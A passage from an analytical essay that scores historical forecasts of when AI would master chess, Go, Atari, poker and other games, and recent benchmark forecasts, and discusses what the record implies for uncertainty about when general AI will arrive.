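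The forecasts show no clear bias toward early or late dates under any of the three rules. Eight of the 14 dated forecasts that missed were too late, and a fair coin would give at least eight heads in 14 tosses about 40% of the time. The overall median becomes 1.0 if the five forecasts that held count as exactly right.

The choice of rule has much more effect on how large the errors look. Ignoring direction, the typical famous forecast that missed was wrong by a factor of 5.4, compared with about 2 for all dated forecasts and about 1.4 for surveys and extrapolations. Anyone who knows only the famous quotations will therefore think forecasters were less accurate than they were. But the figure for famous forecasts is based on only four misses, and the figure for surveys and extrapolations depends partly on the scoring rules. The extrapolations by Bostrom and by Hsu and colleagues had much larger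 errors, and the tally excludes them only because one was conditional and the other gave an earliest date.

Adding the three forecasts of "never", from Smyslov, Levy and Kasparov's other remark, would change the overall balance more than the rules do. Forecasts that were too late would rise from eight to 11 out of 22, against six that were too early. The median ratio would stay at 1.4. The larger count is probably a fairer picture of opinion about chess, although it includes Kasparov three times.

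Grouping the forecasts by decade shows little, because Simon's is the only one from the 1950s and none from the 1970s includes a date. The typical ratio seems to rise over time, but that could simply be because later forecasters had less room to be too early.

### Both lists from chess

Chess forecasts erred in both directions, though people often contrast Simon's error about chess with Coulom's about Go, as if experts were too confident about one game and too cautious about the other. A skeptic can cite Simon, McCarthy, Berliner and Levy's extrapolation, while someone who expects general AI soon can cite Smyslov, Kasparov, the Edmonton survey and Hyatt. Each could find an example in 1989 alone, when Berliner gave computers four years and Kasparov said "never."

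Individual forecasters appear on both lists too. Levy's extrapolation for chess was too early and his answer at Edmonton was too late.

A forecaster's occupation may have affected the direction of the error. Simon, McCarthy and Berliner, who built programs, gave dates that were too early, while the forecasts of the chess champions Smyslov and Kasparov were too late. Kasparov also had a title to defend, so he was hardly a neutral judge. When Hsu and colleagues told him that their next machine would search a billion positions a second, he conceded that it might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Hyatt and Coulom are clear exceptions to the pattern, since they built leading chess and Go programs respectively but their forecasts were far too late.

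The errors in Go forecasts are less balanced. The two forecasts that were too early, by Cook and Yamashita, each missed by about a year, whereas those by Hut and Coulom were too late by a factor of more than five. A skeptic would struggle to make a good list of overoptimistic forecasts from these rows. The answers to Cook's 1997 survey might provide one, since Tromp was prepared to bet that they were too optimistic, but his opinion doesn't tell us which dates the respondents gave.

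### Which win counts

The chess tally depends heavily on which milestone is used. Whitley thought the Edmonton question was about when a computer became demonstrably better than the champion. Deep Blue won its match, but Levy (1997) did not conclude in his review of chess predictions that it was the better player. He placed it among the world's top four, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

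Superiority is harder to date. Three matches between leading players and programs were drawn in 2002 and 2003, and a program running on an ordinary desktop computer decisively beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. With 2006 as the outcome, the ratios for the two groups become:

Edmonton median: 11 / 17 ≈ 0.65

newsgroup median: 12.5 / 13 ≈ 0.96

If the champion's defeat is dated to 2006 instead of 1997, both forecasts change from too late to too early, and Kasparov's statement about the end of the century is right. The full tally is then eight too early, five too late and six that held, so the slight lean toward too late reverses. The Edmonton mean of 2005, which looked twice too long, would be a year short. The wording favors 1997, since the question was when a program would "defeat" the champion, but a skeptic could reasonably prefer 2006.

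The same test makes little difference to the Go forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the May version. Moving the milestone from the Lee Sedol match to the May 2017 match lowers Coulom's ratio from 5.5 to 3.3 but leaves every Go forecast on the same side of the milestone.

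The analysis above uses 19 forecasts, but many more exist. The Edmonton survey alone had 43 answers, only five of which appear by name in Whitley's summary. Levy's 1997 review covers two decades of chess predictions and measures the error in each, so it is the obvious source for extending the count. The dates Cook collected in 1997 would most improve the Go count. Nearly all the forecasts in the table come from English-language sources, but Go is played mostly in East Asia, and forecasts by Japanese, Chinese and Korean professionals could easily outnumber those counted.

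The forecasters are not independent either. Levy made three of the 19 forecasts, one of them in reply to McCarthy, and also answered the Edmonton survey. Hsu made one, answered the same survey, and was building the machine that settled most of the chess forecasts. More forecasts from this circle would add less information than an equal number of independent ones.

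## Game forecasts in surveys with a fixed list of questions

The count of chess and Go forecasts includes only predictions that someone recorded and a later writer found. A survey with a fixed list of questions avoids most of this selection, because respondents give their dates before anyone knows the outcomes. Nobody can later add a forecast because it failed badly or drop one because it was dull and correct, and milestones that are never reached stay on the list.

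A fixed list of questions still leaves room for selection. Researchers choose the questions, the people they invite choose whether to answer, and someone later decides which milestones AI has reached. In the best-known survey of this kind, that last decision considerably changes the results for games.

### The 2016 questions

In May and June 2016, 352 machine learning researchers, about a fifth of those invited, answered questions about the future of AI. Part of the survey asked each researcher when AI would be able to do four narrow tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording and the median answers. Eight of the 32 tasks involved games. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol less than two months before the survey opened, so instead of ordinary Go, the survey asked when a program would beat the best players after training on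 only as many games as they had played, which for Lee was probably about 50,000.

A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

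| Task | Median wait for an even chance (years) | Median chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 5 | 70% |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 5 | 40% |
| Beat the best Go players after a human's number of games | 8.5 | 10% |
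| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games | 10 | 50% |
| Play a random new computer game as well as a novice after less than 10 minutes | 10 | 25% |
| Explain a program's moves to a layperson | 10 | 30% |

The two columns come from different groups of people, whose answers don't always agree. For the Go task, one group gave a 50% chance of success within 8.5 years, while the other gave a 10% chance within ten. The most likely causes are the wording of the question and the small number of answers. According to the tables in Zhang and colleagues, the three-year median for poker comes from 20 people, whose answers ranged from zero to 15 years. Only 12 people estimated the number of years for StarCraft, and their answers ranged from two to 60.

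### A score for the whole list

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 tasks in February 2023. He judged that AI had done ten of them and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Levermore used the answers from the group that named years. For each task he took the highest of the three probabilities whose date had arrived 5.5 years after the survey, and he allowed labs one more year to do the work. Three of the game tasks show how the penalties differ:

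poker, 90% and done: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

Angry Birds, 50% and not done: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

explaining moves, 10% and done: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

The experts' average score over all 32 tasks was 0.21. It would have been worse if their expected times for every task had been multiplied by 1.5 (0.26) or divided by 1.5 (0.29). Even a shift by a factor of 1.2 in either direction would have made it worse. So the experts' dates were not generally too early or too late by a large factor, at least over the first six or seven years.

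The score doesn't show much skill at telling the tasks apart. A person who knew that AI would do ten of the 32 tasks, but had no idea which, could have given each a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. Levermore's method is a little unfair to the experts, though. If they gave a task a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, he entered 10% at 5.5 years, when they presumably meant something higher. He also shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, and the one shuffle he reports scored a worse 0.31, which suggests the experts had some idea which tasks would come first.

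Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and in robotics. The median forecast dates for four game tasks had passed by then, but programs had managed only poker, not Angry Birds, StarCraft or the 20-minute Atari task. Go, by contrast, is usually cited as a game that AI mastered sooner than experts expected. AlphaGo's win may have made researchers too hopeful about other games, but no earlier survey had asked the same questions, so their answers can't be compared with earlier ones.

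The forecast for Angry Birds, a game in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, is the worst miss. The group that named years had put a 90% chance on success within six years. Levermore, replying to readers of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, the forum version of his post, said the main reason was probably that no lab had seriously tried. Zhang and colleagues report a different explanation from the organizers of the annual Angry Birds contest, who suspected that the task was not yet feasible because deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo's networks, does not suit it. Most winners of the contest have been academic groups with much less computing power than a large company.

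If Levermore is right, the Angry Birds forecast might not have been wrong, because the question was about what a top lab could do, not what any lab had done. He guessed that if the top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four tasks: Angry Birds, 20-minute Atari, the Go task and folding laundry. Brundage had argued that DeepMind's unusual effort brought the Go milestone forward. A lack of effort can also delay a milestone, and a grader who looks only at public results will then record the forecast as too early.

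### A second grading and a second survey

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 magazine article, Alexander compared the median date for each task with the year in which he thought AI had first done it. He concluded that the experts had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. The dates in his table seem to show eight forecasts that were too early, because five tasks were still undone after their median year and three were done six months to a year late. He may have excused some near misses. Like Levermore, he judged three of the game forecasts too early, the 2019 forecast for poker exactly right, and the forecast for explaining moves too late.

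The two gradings are not independent, because Alexander commented on the forum version of Levermore's post. That version counted StarCraft as done and explaining moves as not done. Alexander pointed out that AlphaStar had not beaten the champions, and that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, could explain its moves in a partial game of chess. Levermore reversed both verdicts, and the experts' score went from 0.19 to 0.21. Alexander in turn accepted that he had misremembered the wording of a speech transcription task.

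The verdict on explaining moves is generous. To test this ability, Levermore played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. He then asked it to imagine watching Agent57, DeepMind's Atari program, play Montezuma's Revenge, and it clearly described what the program might be doing and why. This shows that ChatGPT could produce a convincing explanation, but not that the explanation was true of any actual program. The survey asked only for an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman," so a convincing one may be enough, though a stricter grader could reasonably reject it.

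Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts until he looked at a second survey. In summer 2022 the same project asked 740 researchers the same questions, and 45 of them had also answered in 2016. Their median date for poker was 2027, eight years after Pluribus had beaten the professionals. They may have assumed that the list included only tasks that had not yet been done, and so concluded that they had misunderstood the question, although a few did answer "zero."

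That excuse doesn't cover the tasks that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. Explaining moves was one of the five, and the panel had put it nine years away:

9 / 0.25 = 36

That forecast ratio is larger than any in the count of chess and Go forecasts, but the wait was very short and the milestone is loosely defined.

The experts' dates should have stayed the same between the surveys if they had learned nothing new, or moved six years later if they had always forecast the same number of years ahead. Alexander found that the median date moved three years later. His figures look worse for games, where the median shift was 5.5 years across eight tasks, compared with 1.5 years for the other 24 tasks.

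Some of the shift to later dates between the 2016 and 2022 surveys was unavoidable. The earlier forecast for Angry Birds was 2020, so anyone who believed in 2022 that AI still hadn't achieved it had to choose a date at least two years later. But this doesn't explain why the forecast for the Go task moved from late 2024 to 2032, since the earlier date had not yet passed. The 2022 panel expected a longer wait for that task than the 2016 panel had.

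In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, forecasts for 13 of the 18 tasks they could compare had moved earlier since 2016, even though they had made the question harder by asking when a task would be "achieved and made public" instead of feasible. For Angry Birds, the estimated date at which researchers saw an even chance of success moved from mid-2020 to late 2022, and the 2022 panel then put it at 2024. But the expected wait shrank from about four years to three and then two, so the forecast date did not stay a fixed number of years away.

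### Disagreements about Atari and poker

Zhang and colleagues recognized only two of the 2016 tasks as done by the start of 2022, and both were games: poker and beating professional testers at all Atari games. They calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected about four of the tracked tasks to be done by then, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who read only their paper could conclude that games were the one area where AI had delivered, although Levermore found that games had lagged. The two accounts differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues credited no language tasks. They thought some might already be feasible, but knew of nobody who had tested recent programs on them.

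The disagreement within games is about Agent57. In March 2020 DeepMind reported that it had beaten a human baseline at all 57 Atari games in a standard test set. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, argued that this probably met the survey's standard, six years before the median date. Grace had helped run the survey, and she worked through the possible objections:

- The human scores for at least 49 of the games came from a professional tester who had practiced each game for about two hours. Better scores are easy to find online, but the question asked only about professional testers.
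- As far as she could tell, Agent57 used no knowledge specific to any one game, though she was not sure of the technical details.
- Agent57 played 57 games, and hundreds exist. But researchers had picked 50 of the 57 more or less at random from a longer list, so a lab that could play these could probably play the rest within a year.

Alexander's list describes the task as beating "the best human Atari players." That standard is stricter than the survey's, and no one had shown that Agent57 met it. Levermore also marked the task as not done. He counted only what labs had publicly achieved, and he may have rejected Agent57 because it had not played every Atari game. Grace's reading fits the question better, because the question was about what a lab could do within a year.

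If Agent57 counts, the wait was 3.8 years and the forecast was much too late:

10 / 3.8 ≈ 2.6

Levermore's method would also raise the experts' Brier penalty on this task from 0.01 to 0.81, their score for the eight game tasks from 0.20 to 0.30, and their score for the whole list from 0.21 to 0.24. On games alone, whether the experts did better or worse than someone who said 50% to everything therefore depends on how one program is judged.

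For poker, all the graders accept Pluribus, but they disagree about what the experts had forecast. Levermore and Alexander used the median answer from the people who named years, which was three. Pluribus's win became public 3.1 years after the survey, so the forecast was almost perfect:

3 / 3.1 ≈ 0.97

Zhang and colleagues also used the people who gave a chance for each period. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rose over time, and then combined the curves by taking the median of the two numbers that define them. The second group expected a longer wait. Its median was a 70% chance within ten years, and if the chance is the same each year, it reaches one half after:

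10 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.3) ≈ 5.8 years

The combined forecast was mid-2021, a wait of about five years:

5 / 3.1 ≈ 1.6

Both methods are defensible. The simple median is easier to check, but it ignores the people who answered the other version of the question, and in this case that makes the experts look better.

The method matters even more for Atari. Both groups' median answers implied an even chance after ten years, but the combined curves put it in late 2033, because a curve made from separate medians need not pass through the median answers. Using that date raises the ratio from 2.6 to about 4.6, close to Coulom's 5.5 for Go. The researchers who answered in 2019, five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, did no better in relative terms. They put an even chance at 2024, so their expected wait was more than eight times too long.

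The word "feasible" also complicates the poker forecast. Pluribus won in July 2019, so by the survey's definition the task had been feasible since July 2018 at the latest. That makes the wait at most 2.1 years and the ratio at least 1.4. Whether beating professionals shows that a program could win the World Series of Poker is also debatable. A reader of *Atari early* pointed out that the tournament involves so much luck that the reader would sometimes win it, but would have almost no chance in the kind of match used to test the programs. The reader also noted that the programs never try to exploit bad players, as a human professional would, so their advantage is greatest against strong opponents. Pluribus had therefore passed a somewhat different and harder test of skill than the survey required.

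### The game tasks in late 2026

By October 2026 the median forecast dates for all eight game tasks had passed. No later survey appears to have scored the tasks, so the 2023 verdicts are still the starting point. If a task was still undone in February 2023, 6.7 years after the survey, its forecast ratio has a maximum, even if a program has done the task since.

| Task | Median date | Status | Verdict on the forecast | Forecast ratio |
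|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | mid-2019 | done, July 2019 | about right | 0.97 |
| Angry Birds | mid-2020 | not done by Feb 2023 | too early | ≤ 0.60 |
| StarCraft II | mid-2021 | not done by Feb 2023 | too early | ≤ 0.75 |
| Atari after 20 minutes | mid-2021 | not done by Feb 2023 | too early | ≤ 0.75 |
| Go on a human's number of games | late 2024 | not done by Feb 2023 | open | unknown |
| All Atari games | mid-2026 | done in March 2020, if Agent57 counts | too late, if so | 2.6, if so |
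| Random new game | mid-2026 | not done by Feb 2023 | open | unknown |
| Explaining moves | mid-2026 | done in late 2022, on a generous reading | too late | 1.5 |

The three "too early" verdicts will stand whatever has happened since 2023, provided that the grader counts only public results. On the survey's own definition they are less secure, and StarCraft is the most doubtful. Another reader of Levermore's forum post argued that DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and that a version without the limit might well have beaten the champions. AlphaStar also didn't play from a video of the screen, as the survey required, but the reader thought that a lab could easily have added this. If beating the champions was feasible when DeepMind published its results in October 2019, the forecast changes from too early to too late:

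5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5

Settling the two open verdicts requires new evidence. General-purpose AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so some may now be able to learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a novice. Learning Go from 50,000 games is a more specialized problem, and a lab might be able to solve it but never have had a reason to try. If programs did both tasks before their median dates and Agent57 counts, the experts' forecasts were too early for three game tasks, too late for four and about right for one. If neither task was feasible in time and Agent57 doesn't count, the forecasts could have been too early for as many as six tasks and too late for only one.

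The other group's ten-year forecasts have now come due too. Levermore set them aside in 2023 because none had come due by then. The group's probabilities for the eight game tasks add up to 3.85, so it expected about four to be feasible by mid-2026. Poker and explaining moves count as two, and Agent57 would add a third. The group would therefore have been close on the total even if nothing had changed since 2023, but it made some large errors on individual tasks, giving Angry Birds a 90% chance and explaining moves only 30%.

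The Angry Birds forecast will also be harder to grade in future because it may have influenced the result. Grace mentions in *Atari early* that the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better.

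## Whether the record supports more than wide uncertainty

Forecasts about games have missed by large factors in both directions, and neither the count of chess and Go forecasts nor the expert surveys show a clear tendency to predict too early or too late. Some people conclude that a forecaster should spread a prediction of general AI over more years but leave its center where it was.

### The case for a wide range

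Muehlhauser took this position in a 2013 essay for MIRI, three years before he published his history of AI forecasts. He wrote that nobody could be confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. By "confident" he meant 70% sure.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the fullest recent case for wide uncertainty in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years. Ord argues that well-informed people disagree so much about timelines that anyone with a narrow range must think nearly all the others are mistaken. He adds that many of these people have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI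 that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he leaves a 10% chance that it will come after 2050.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that everyone should be unsure, because one camp might know more. Game forecasts add evidence because we know how they turned out. Simon and Coulom knew their fields as well as anyone, and both were wrong by a factor of four or more. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* about nuclear weapons and powered flight, which people foresaw but mistimed in both directions.

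Rearranging the forecast ratio turns errors like Simon's and Coulom's into a range of dates:

actual wait = expected wait / forecast ratio

If an expert says general AI is ten years away, and might be as wrong as Coulom or as Simon, the ends of the range are:

10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8 years

10 / 0.25 = 40 years

So a ten-year forecast is compatible with an arrival in about 2 to 40 years.

The record gives little reason to change the central estimate of when general AI will arrive. Applying the median ratio of 1.4 for dated chess and Go forecasts that missed would shorten a ten-year estimate to about seven years. But the slight tendency to predict dates that were too late disappears or reverses under other reasonable scoring choices, so the correction is too fragile to apply to general AI.

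### How fame inflates the range

The range from 2 to 40 years comes from two forecasts that people quote because they missed so badly. The worst error in any collection depends partly on how many forecasts the collector searched. Suppose half of all errors are smaller than a factor of two, and errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, so that a forecast is as likely to be half the true wait as double it. Among 14 forecasts, the worst error in each direction would typically be a factor of about six. Among 100 forecasts from equally accurate forecasters, it would be about 13.

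The same bell curve shows what a ten-year forecast implies under each of the three inclusion rules. The typical errors under those rules were factors of about 5.4, 2 and 1.4.

| Arrival after a ten-year forecast | If errors resemble famous quotations | If they resemble all dated forecasts | If they resemble surveys and extrapolations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 26% | 6% | under 1% |
| 2 to 5 years | 13% | 19% | 8% |
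| 5 to 10 years | 11% | 25% | 42% |
| 10 to 20 years | 11% | 25% | 42% |
| 20 to 40 years | 10% | 16% | 8% |
| More than 40 years | 29% | 9% | under 1% |

Someone who knows only the famous quotations would put more than half of the probability outside 2 to 40 years. Under the wider count, only 15% falls outside that range, and half falls between 5 and 20 years. So 2 to 40 years is a reasonable outer range but greatly overstates the usual error. The last column is probably too narrow, because it rests on only four misses.

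Another kind of selection makes the record look better than it should at the long end, because every ratio in the count comes from a game that a program eventually won. If a milestone forecast in the 1960s still hasn't arrived, its ratio is unknown and keeps falling, as I. J. Good's has for his forecast of an explosive advance in 1978. Chess and Go therefore can't be used to estimate how much probability belongs beyond 40 years. Ord's range extends to a century, so he needs reasons other than games for the part beyond 40 years.

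### Chess in 1957 or Go in 2014

Both sides can accept all this and still argue that one part of the record is more relevant than the rest. Skeptics say that general AI today is like chess in 1957, when experts had promising programs but could not see how long the hardest part would take. The biggest recent advances in AI have been in mathematics and programming, where a system can attempt a problem many times, check each answer and learn from the attempts that worked. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord suggests that the hardest part might be learning other kinds of work, most of which don't allow this kind of check. He says that a system learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

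Advocates of short timelines say that general AI is more like Go in 2014. Programs had already reached a strong amateur level, and a large company was about to spend far more on the problem than anyone had before. Experts who looked at the remaining gap and the past rate of progress expected that closing the gap would take about ten years, but it took two.

These similarities are real, but they don't separate the two cases very well. Go programmers in 2014 also lacked something crucial, a good way for a program to judge a position, and most did not know where it would come from. They had it within two years. Chess had grandmaster-strength machines and a capable team by 1990, but beating Kasparov took seven more years. So neither a missing method nor strong programs with a serious team behind them is enough to tell how long the wait will be.

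The clearest difference between chess in 1957 and Go in 2014 is that chess was almost 40 years from its milestone and Go was less than two years away. We know this only because both milestones have been reached. Either side could even make its case from chess alone, by choosing 1957 or 1995. Anyone who compares today to one of these years is therefore already assuming how long the wait will be.

A small calculation makes the circularity plain. Suppose a reader gives a probability *p* to the view that general AI is like chess in 1957, and the rest to the view that it is like Go in 2014, and takes the waits literally:

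chance of arrival within ten years = 1 − *p*

The answer is the same probability that the reader assigned to the Go comparison at the start, because the history of the two games gives no reason to change it.

The comparison would be informative if people could measure how far a field had come without already knowing when it would finish. In chess and Go they roughly could, because both programs and champions had ratings or ranks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 expert survey, argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run trends, including those in game playing, have been steady enough for experts to use. Chess offers some support for this, since according to MIRI, people who extended the trend in computer chess, such as Ray Kurzweil in 1990, came very close to the right year.

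This is the best argument that the record supports more than wide uncertainty, but it depends on having a suitable trend. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that a useful one would need steady progress and a known level at which strong AI had clearly arrived, and he knew of no measure with both. Researchers have since found trends that look steadier. The research organization METR tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. But Ord points out that even if this trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what task length corresponds to general AI. AI keeps mastering tests that once looked very hard, and there may be one or ten more layers of ability to go.

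The comparison with Go also has a weakness, because forecasters in 2026 already allow for the heavy spending that Coulom didn't foresee. Ord thinks the growth in computing power may even slow. Some of the past growth came from companies raising their budgets and diverting existing chips to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. That may be a good reason to expect slower progress, but it is an argument about chip supply and doesn't depend on past forecasts about chess.

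### Many forecasts, few events

The count includes 19 forecasts, but most depend on two events, Deep Blue's win and AlphaGo's. If either had come at a different time, a group of ratios would have changed together.

The 1989 survey at Edmonton shows how misleading this can be. MIRI, drawing on a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn, gives a fuller breakdown of the 43 answers than the newsgroup summary did. Thirteen people named a year from 1992 to 1995, one correctly named 1997, 28 named a year from 1998 to 2056, and one said "never." So 29 were too late and 13 too early. If those 42 misses had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side, such a lopsided result would occur only about 1% of the time.

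The survey's 43 answers were not independent, because they were all about the same match. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single point. If it had lost narrowly, and no program had beaten a champion until Kramnik's defeat in 2006, at least half of the answers would have been too early, since the median was 2000. The survey is good evidence that its respondents overestimated the wait for this one event, but much weaker evidence that experts generally overestimate such waits.

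Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent observations a clustered set is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *m* is the average number about each event, and *r* is the correlation between errors about the same event. With 19 forecasts split between two games, *m* is 9.5. Nobody has measured *r*, but two plausible values give:

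if *r* = 0.5: 19 / 5.25 ≈ 3.6

if *r* = 0.2: 19 / 2.7 ≈ 7.0

The correlation must be well below 1, because Simon in 1957 and the Edmonton respondents in 1989 made opposite errors about the same milestone. Still, four to seven observations are far too few to establish a modest tendency to err in one direction. Even if computers had clearly mastered both games sooner than experts expected, unbiased forecasters would make that pair of errors by chance one time in four.

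Other games add only a little evidence. Poker and StarCraft are separate events, but there are few dated forecasts for them. The expert surveys cover eight game tasks, but the same kind of researcher answered every question. A single change in the field, such as a new training method, could also affect several tasks at once.

### A clear win condition and a contested target

Forecasts about games are easy to score because everyone can see who won. But clear results also make games unusually easy for machines to learn, since a program can play against itself and see whether it won each time. Methods that brought sudden progress in Go might therefore bring slower progress elsewhere.

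This supports the skeptics if a forecaster has assumed that AI will progress as fast in other work as in games. It doesn't show that forecasts of general AI tend to be too early, since a careful forecaster may already have allowed for the difference.

General AI is also a less definite target. In Forethought's essay, Ord compares the forecasters to hikers climbing a mountain that rises through the clouds, who can't say exactly when they entered the cloud but later all agree that they are above it. He notes that a February 2026 *Nature* article argued that existing AI should count as general AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, set a far higher standard, requiring AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. In their view, this also takes cheap, capable robots and an enormous expansion of chip production.

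General AI is a vague target. Depending on the definition, the wait for it might be zero or several decades, so a scorer could make the same forecast look far too early or far too late. In chess, the choice between 1997 and 2006 moved the milestone by only nine years, yet it reversed which way the whole count leaned.

This problem extends well beyond AI. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for lessons in forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little of value, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. Game wins can also mislead people about how close general AI is. *AGI Progress Report* notes that some people took AlphaGo and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson for stronger AI than they were.

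Forecasts of general AI therefore probably have larger errors than forecasts about games. A vague target is a reason to widen the range of plausible dates further, but not to move it earlier or later.

### Recent forecasts outside games

Since 2021 forecasters have also made many predictions about benchmarks, which are sets of test problems scored by a fixed method. Benchmarks are closer than games to the abilities that general AI would need, and many of the predictions came from contests or surveys that fixed the questions in advance.

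The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made the best-known case that experts had expected too little progress in *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence, 2023). In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI test scores for June 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of high school competition problems, they expected about 13%, and the best score was 50%. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress on MATH.

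Cotra's evidence for surprise is strong, but it rests on few questions. Only two of the contest's six questions were about language models. The MATH result came from a single paper published one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so if the deadline had been two days earlier, the 13% forecast would have been too high. Some of her other evidence comes from researchers who said after ChatGPT appeared that it had surprised them. Their statements are informative, but they include no dated forecasts to score.

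The surprise was also smaller the second time, at least for Steinhardt. In mid-2022 he made his own forecasts for the following summer, and the results were near the middle of his ranges, slightly below his median for MATH and slightly above it for MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasts in his follow-up contest were again too low. It also claims that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade," which is a broader claim than the scored forecasts support.

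The results from a larger set of questions are more mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzes forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all the other measures are very informative about AI, since one of them tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

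Forecasters in a 2022 tournament leaned more strongly toward underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved. The four AI outcomes it highlights were scores on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

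In the same tournament, both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

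The questions were fixed in advance, but the scored subset was not entirely neutral. Forecasters had to name the year of the first olympiad gold medal, so that question could be resolved by 2025 only because AI had won one. Lehmann described this effect, in which early successes are counted before late ones can be. It is a reason to wait for the remaining questions before judging the size of the lean, though it doesn't excuse the 2.3%.

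By 2025, benchmark forecasts were more accurate. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed had 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for tests of machine learning research (1.1, against a result of 1.13) and very hard mathematics (40%, against 40.7%). The forecasts were too low for cybersecurity (62%, against 82%) and computer use (60%, against 72.6%), and too high for a programming test called SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%). Respondents expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

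Kokotajlo and his colleagues made a similar error about programming. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

| Scored forecasts | Expected too little | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's 2021 contest, as told by Planned Obsolescence | MATH, MMLU | none of the two |
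| Questions from 2019, scored by Prieto | benchmarks | computing power, research papers |
| 2022 tournament, scored by Forecasting Research Institute | benchmarks, olympiad gold | climate technology |
| 2025 survey, reviewed by Epoch AI | cybersecurity, computer use, revenue | programming, public concern |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks of problems with checkable answers, especially between 2021 and 2023, but their errors about AI's wider effects went in both directions. The record therefore supports shortening timelines that still reflect 2021 expectations of language models.

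Most forecasters have already shortened their timelines. Ord notes that, over five years, the average estimate on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. Shortening a current forecast again because of the MATH result would count the same surprise twice.

These studies also tested whether recent accuracy was related to views about the longer term. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's scores on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it to take longer. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for general AI.

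### Whether wide uncertainty says anything

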